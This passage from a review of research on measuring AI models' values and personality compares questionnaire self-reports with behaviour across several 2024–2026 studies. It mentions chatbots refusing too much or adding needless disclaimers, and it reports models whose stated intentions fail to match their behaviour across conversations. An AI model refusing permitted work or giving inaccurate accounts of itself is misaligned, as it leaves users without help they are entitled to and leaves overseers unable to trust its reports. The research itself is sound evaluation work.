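The last figure, a median correlation near zero across 14 configurations, is the most damaging for value inventories. A correlation over only ten values can easily be off by 0.3 for one model, but a median across 14 is harder to dismiss. Didenko and colleagues cite this median as a reason not to merge results from different formats into one profile.

GLM-4.7's results for one situation differed across three methods. It gave its highest rating to a response about support and financial advice, but when it had to choose between responses, a different one won all eight of its comparisons. Its own answer was about legal options, safety and regaining control. Averaging these results would not accurately describe any of them.

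The drop from 0.73 to 0.43 probably exaggerates the inconsistency. Models rate and choose between the same prewritten responses, which keep the same value labels, but their free answers need new labels, and those contain errors. Labeling errors alone could produce the whole drop if the free-answer profiles were about a third as reliable as the choice profiles, since (0.43/0.73)² is about 0.35. No configuration had enough scorable text in all four collections, so *STONIC* treats these correlations as descriptive. However, ConflictScope also found that models favored different values in free text than in multiple-choice answers.

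Option position affected the choices in all 18 configurations with enough data to test it. Ten leaned toward the option labeled "A" and eight leaned away from it. The strongest leanings were moderate. One configuration chose "A" about 66% of the time, and another chose it about 39% of the time.

The models were most consistent in preferring their own writing. When models later compared their own free answers with the prewritten responses, all 17 configurations that met the criteria preferred their own, usually by a wide margin. This shows some continuity in behavior, but not necessarily in values, because a model may recognize or favor its own style. Many models preferred their own answer even when it expressed different values from those they had favored before.

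Song and colleagues avoided having to label new text by calculating how likely eight models were to produce each of several prewritten responses to everyday questions. Earlier research had linked these responses to particular values in people. The resulting value rankings correlated with those from the PVQ at only 0.31 on average, while rankings from two versions of the PVQ correlated at 0.74. In all eight models, power ranked higher by this measure than on the questionnaire, and hedonism ranked lower.

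Longer texts are less probable, so a response's length can affect its score, but the gap remained significant after the researchers adjusted for length. They also checked whether the responses were related to the questionnaire at all. In people they were, since participants identified more with responses that matched their own questionnaire profiles.

Both studies used models with downloadable weights, because *STONIC* also examined the models' internal states and Song's team needed the probability of whole texts. Neither study covers proprietary models such as Claude, Gemini and the main GPT models, which may be more consistent.

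### Asking about a specific act

A defender of questionnaires could reply that broad scores predict single acts poorly in people too. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026) take this reply seriously in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*. In people, the correlation between a broad personality trait and a specific behavior rarely exceeds about 0.20. The correlation between intentions and behavior is higher, at about 0.47, when the question names the behavior. For example, someone's plan to vote on Tuesday is a better predictor of whether they will vote than their general conscientiousness is.

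The researchers therefore compared the Big Five with questions based on the theory of planned behavior, which predicts an act from a person's intention, attitude, sense of social pressure and sense of control. A Big Five item might ask whether the model sees itself as cautious, while the corresponding specific item asked whether it intended to flip cards carefully in a particular card game.

They gave both kinds of questions to 11 models they class as frontier models, including Claude 4.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1. The models then did four tasks, either in the same conversation as the questions or in a new one. The table gives the average correlation between the specific self-reports and behavior.

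| Behavior | Same conversation | Separate conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Honesty about its own confidence | 0.67 | 0.53 |
| Giving in to group pressure | 0.47 | −0.07 |
| Taking risks in a card game | 0.22 | 0.12 |
| Stereotyped associations | −0.59 | −0.66 |

In the same conversation, models' stated intentions correlated with their behavior at an average of 0.40 on the first three tasks, about the same as in humans. Big Five scores barely predicted behavior on those tasks, with correlations of at most 0.07. The correlation for stereotypes was negative, meaning that models made more stereotyped associations when they reported a stronger intention to avoid bias. Kocielnik and colleagues compare this to people whose efforts to suppress a bias backfire.

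Testing in separate conversations is more realistic, because developers usually give a model the questionnaire long before a user talks to it. In separate conversations, the correlation disappeared or turned negative for nine of the 11 models. Claude 4.5 Haiku's correlation fell only from 0.75 to 0.65, while Qwen 235B's fell from 0.72 to −0.14.

The results for group pressure suggest why. The models' descriptions of themselves were fairly consistent between the two settings (0.59), but their behavior in one setting was unrelated to their behavior in the other (−0.02). Having the questionnaire in the conversation seems to have changed what the models did. A question about a policy can act as a mild instruction to follow it, so when answers and behavior correlate highly within one conversation, the questionnaire may have influenced the behavior it appears to predict.

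When the models played 30 personas, their self-reports usually became more consistent across conversations, but none of the nine models regained a clear link between self-report and behavior. A company could therefore give its chatbot a cautious persona and find that it describes itself as cautious but takes the same risks as before.

The researchers calculated these correlations only within each model, across conditions that varied the temperature, the system prompt and the wording of the policy. If a model always reported high honesty and always behaved honestly, there would be no variation to correlate, and its accurate self-reports would seem to have no predictive value. These correlations therefore can't show whether the model with the highest honesty score is the most honest of the 11.

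Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, compared models' self-reports on 300 items with people's ratings of 2,500 samples of the models' writing. The average correlation was only 0.09, with wordiness a partial exception at 0.40. The items described things that chatbots do, such as refusing too much or adding needless disclaimers, so borrowed human concepts can't fully explain the weak correlation.

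### Whether many acts would rescue broad scores

Even if a broad value predicts any one act poorly, it may predict the average of many acts quite well, because circumstances that affect single acts tend to cancel out. Suppose a value score correlates with each act at r, and the acts correlate with each other at c. Its correlation with the average of n acts is

r√n / √(1 + (n − 1)c)

If a value score correlates 0.20 with each single act, and the acts correlate 0.10 with one another, the score correlates 0.53 with the average of 20 acts. A weak correlation in one card game therefore doesn't refute a value score. Researchers can collect many acts more easily from a model, which they can give hundreds of tasks, than from a person, whom they would have to observe over time.

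But this reply doesn't explain much of the results from *STONIC* and Song's team, which both averaged over many situations and still found weak agreement with the PVQ. Didenko and colleagues cite two other teams with similar results. One compared models' value scores with their ratings of related actions and found correlations of roughly 0.1 to 0.3, some not significant or negative. The other used a donation task and found correlations below 0.3.

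Specific stated preferences predict behavior better, even in recent proprietary models. *Value Leakage* (2026) told models to use a tool to transfer money to a recipient. The tool always returned an error, and the study measured effort by counting how often each model tried. It also had each model rate how much it liked the idea of a donation to that recipient. The ratings correlated with the number of attempts at 0.62 for Claude Opus 4.8, 0.50 for GPT-5.5 and 0.42 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. However, the ratings concerned the same recipient as the task, not a general value such as benevolence.

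A questionnaire may also predict a model's behavior correctly while revealing little about that model in particular. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) reports that models' descriptions of their own behavior fit other models almost as well as they fit the models that gave them, with an advantage of only 0.02. Other models' answers about themselves predicted a model's behavior better than its own answers did (0.35 against 0.24). If nearly all chatbots describe themselves as honest and nearly all are usually honest, the questionnaire will look accurate without helping anyone choose between them. Researchers can check for this by predicting each model's behavior from other models' answers and seeing whether its own answers predict it any better.

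### Items tied to people's values

Researchers can write items that resemble real use instead of borrowing an inventory. For *Value Portrait*, Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) collected 104 questions that people had put to chatbots, an advice column or Reddit, and had GPT-4o write five different responses to each. Song's team took its prewritten responses from this collection, which is also one of the four collections behind *STONIC*.

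Other datasets label a text with the values that readers think it expresses. Han and colleagues considered this unreliable because readers may apply stereotypes. They instead gave 681 people the 21-item PVQ and asked them how similar each response was to their own thoughts. If people who scored high on security tended to identify with a response, the team labeled it a security item. When they checked samples from two earlier datasets this way, only 5% and 10% of the items matched their original labels.

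Han and colleagues had 44 models rate the responses with the same question and scale. The ratings were generally high for benevolence, security and self-direction, and low for tradition, power and achievement. The items for each value were consistent, with alphas between 0.76 and 0.96.

The scores are still relative because Han and colleagues centered them by subtracting each model's average rating. As with forced-choice scores, a value's relationship to an outside measure such as safety therefore depends partly on how the other values relate to that measure. Publishing the models' average ratings would let readers recover the original ratings.

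Selecting the items adds a new error. About 46 people rated each response, and in a group of that size, chance produces a correlation beyond ±0.3 about 4% of the time. The researchers checked 520 responses against ten values, and 549 links passed this threshold. Up to about 220 of them could have passed by chance. Song's team later found that links estimated from some participants predicted the answers of others, so the links aren't mostly noise. But if a value has few items, much of its score could come from items that were selected by chance.

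An answer that reflects how much a person values security may also reflect something else in a model. When Han and colleagues told GPT-4o to prioritize benevolence, its benevolence score rose by 0.11 and its security score by 1.08. They take this as a sign that GPT-4o doesn't understand benevolence well. It could equally mean that the items don't separate the two values in a model, or that the benevolence ratings were already near the top of the scale.

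*Value Portrait* has been checked mainly against another questionnaire, the PVQ, rather than against what models do. It shows that people's answers to its items agree with their PVQ scores, which is good evidence that the items measure values in people. For models, it still collects only self-reports of which responses they identify with. *STONIC* found the weakest relationship between ratings and choices in this collection, with models choosing the higher-rated response about 62% of the time.

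### Values read from text

Generative Psychometrics for Values, the method that Ye and colleagues proposed in 2024, needs no questionnaire at all. A language model breaks a text into short statements of what its author cares about, such as "I believe that everyone deserves equal rights and opportunities." A second model, trained for this purpose and called ValueLlama, decides whether each statement is relevant to a value and whether it supports or opposes it. The score for one statement is

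score = probability of support − probability of opposition

The value's overall score is the average over all relevant statements and runs from −1 to 1.

These scores have no fixed total, so the method avoids the oldest objection to forced-choice inventories. But the average measures how favorably a model speaks of a value when it comes up, not how important the value is to the model. A model that mentions security once, favorably, can score as high as one that brings it up in every answer. Almost any chatbot will speak well of kindness, and all 17 models scored between 0.87 and 1.00 on benevolence.

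The method also adds the scorer's errors to those of the model under test. Trained annotators accepted about 90% of the extracted statements as accurate descriptions of the author's values. ValueLlama classified relevance correctly for 90% of test items and support or opposition correctly for 91.5%. If these errors are independent, about 74% of statements would pass through all three steps without error. Averaging over many statements reduces random errors, but it does not correct a scorer that consistently mistakes one value for another.

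Free answers from chatbots may be harder to score than the questionnaire items used in the test. In *STONIC*, a version of this method found no values in almost half of the answers, while another scorer found several in nearly every answer. Three human annotators agreed only moderately on which values 200 of the answers expressed, so part of the difficulty is in the task itself.

Ye and colleagues report that their scores fit Schwartz's circle better across the 17 models than questionnaire scores do. They suggest this may be because ValueLlama learned during training how values relate to each other. If so, ValueLlama may produce the circle whatever text it scores, and the circle is no better evidence of a model's priorities than the one Pellert's team found in the questionnaire's wording.

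A simple classifier used the value scores to predict which of two models was safer according to SALAD-Bench, a collection of safety tests. It was right 86% of the time with values read from text and 57% with questionnaire scores, where guessing would give 50%. Each round tested only four models, which form six pairs, so the results varied widely between rounds. The 86% is also for the most successful of several value systems, which is based on Hofstede's cultural dimensions. With Schwartz's ten values, the classifier was right 73% of the time.

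The comparison also favored the new method because Ye and colleagues inferred values from answers to prompts taken from SALAD-Bench's data. A model that refuses to help build a weapon earns a high safety score, and the same kind of reply includes sentences that express caution. The questionnaires had to predict safety from ratings of unrelated portraits. A more convincing test would use values inferred from ordinary conversations about work, family or money to predict how the same models respond to dangerous requests.
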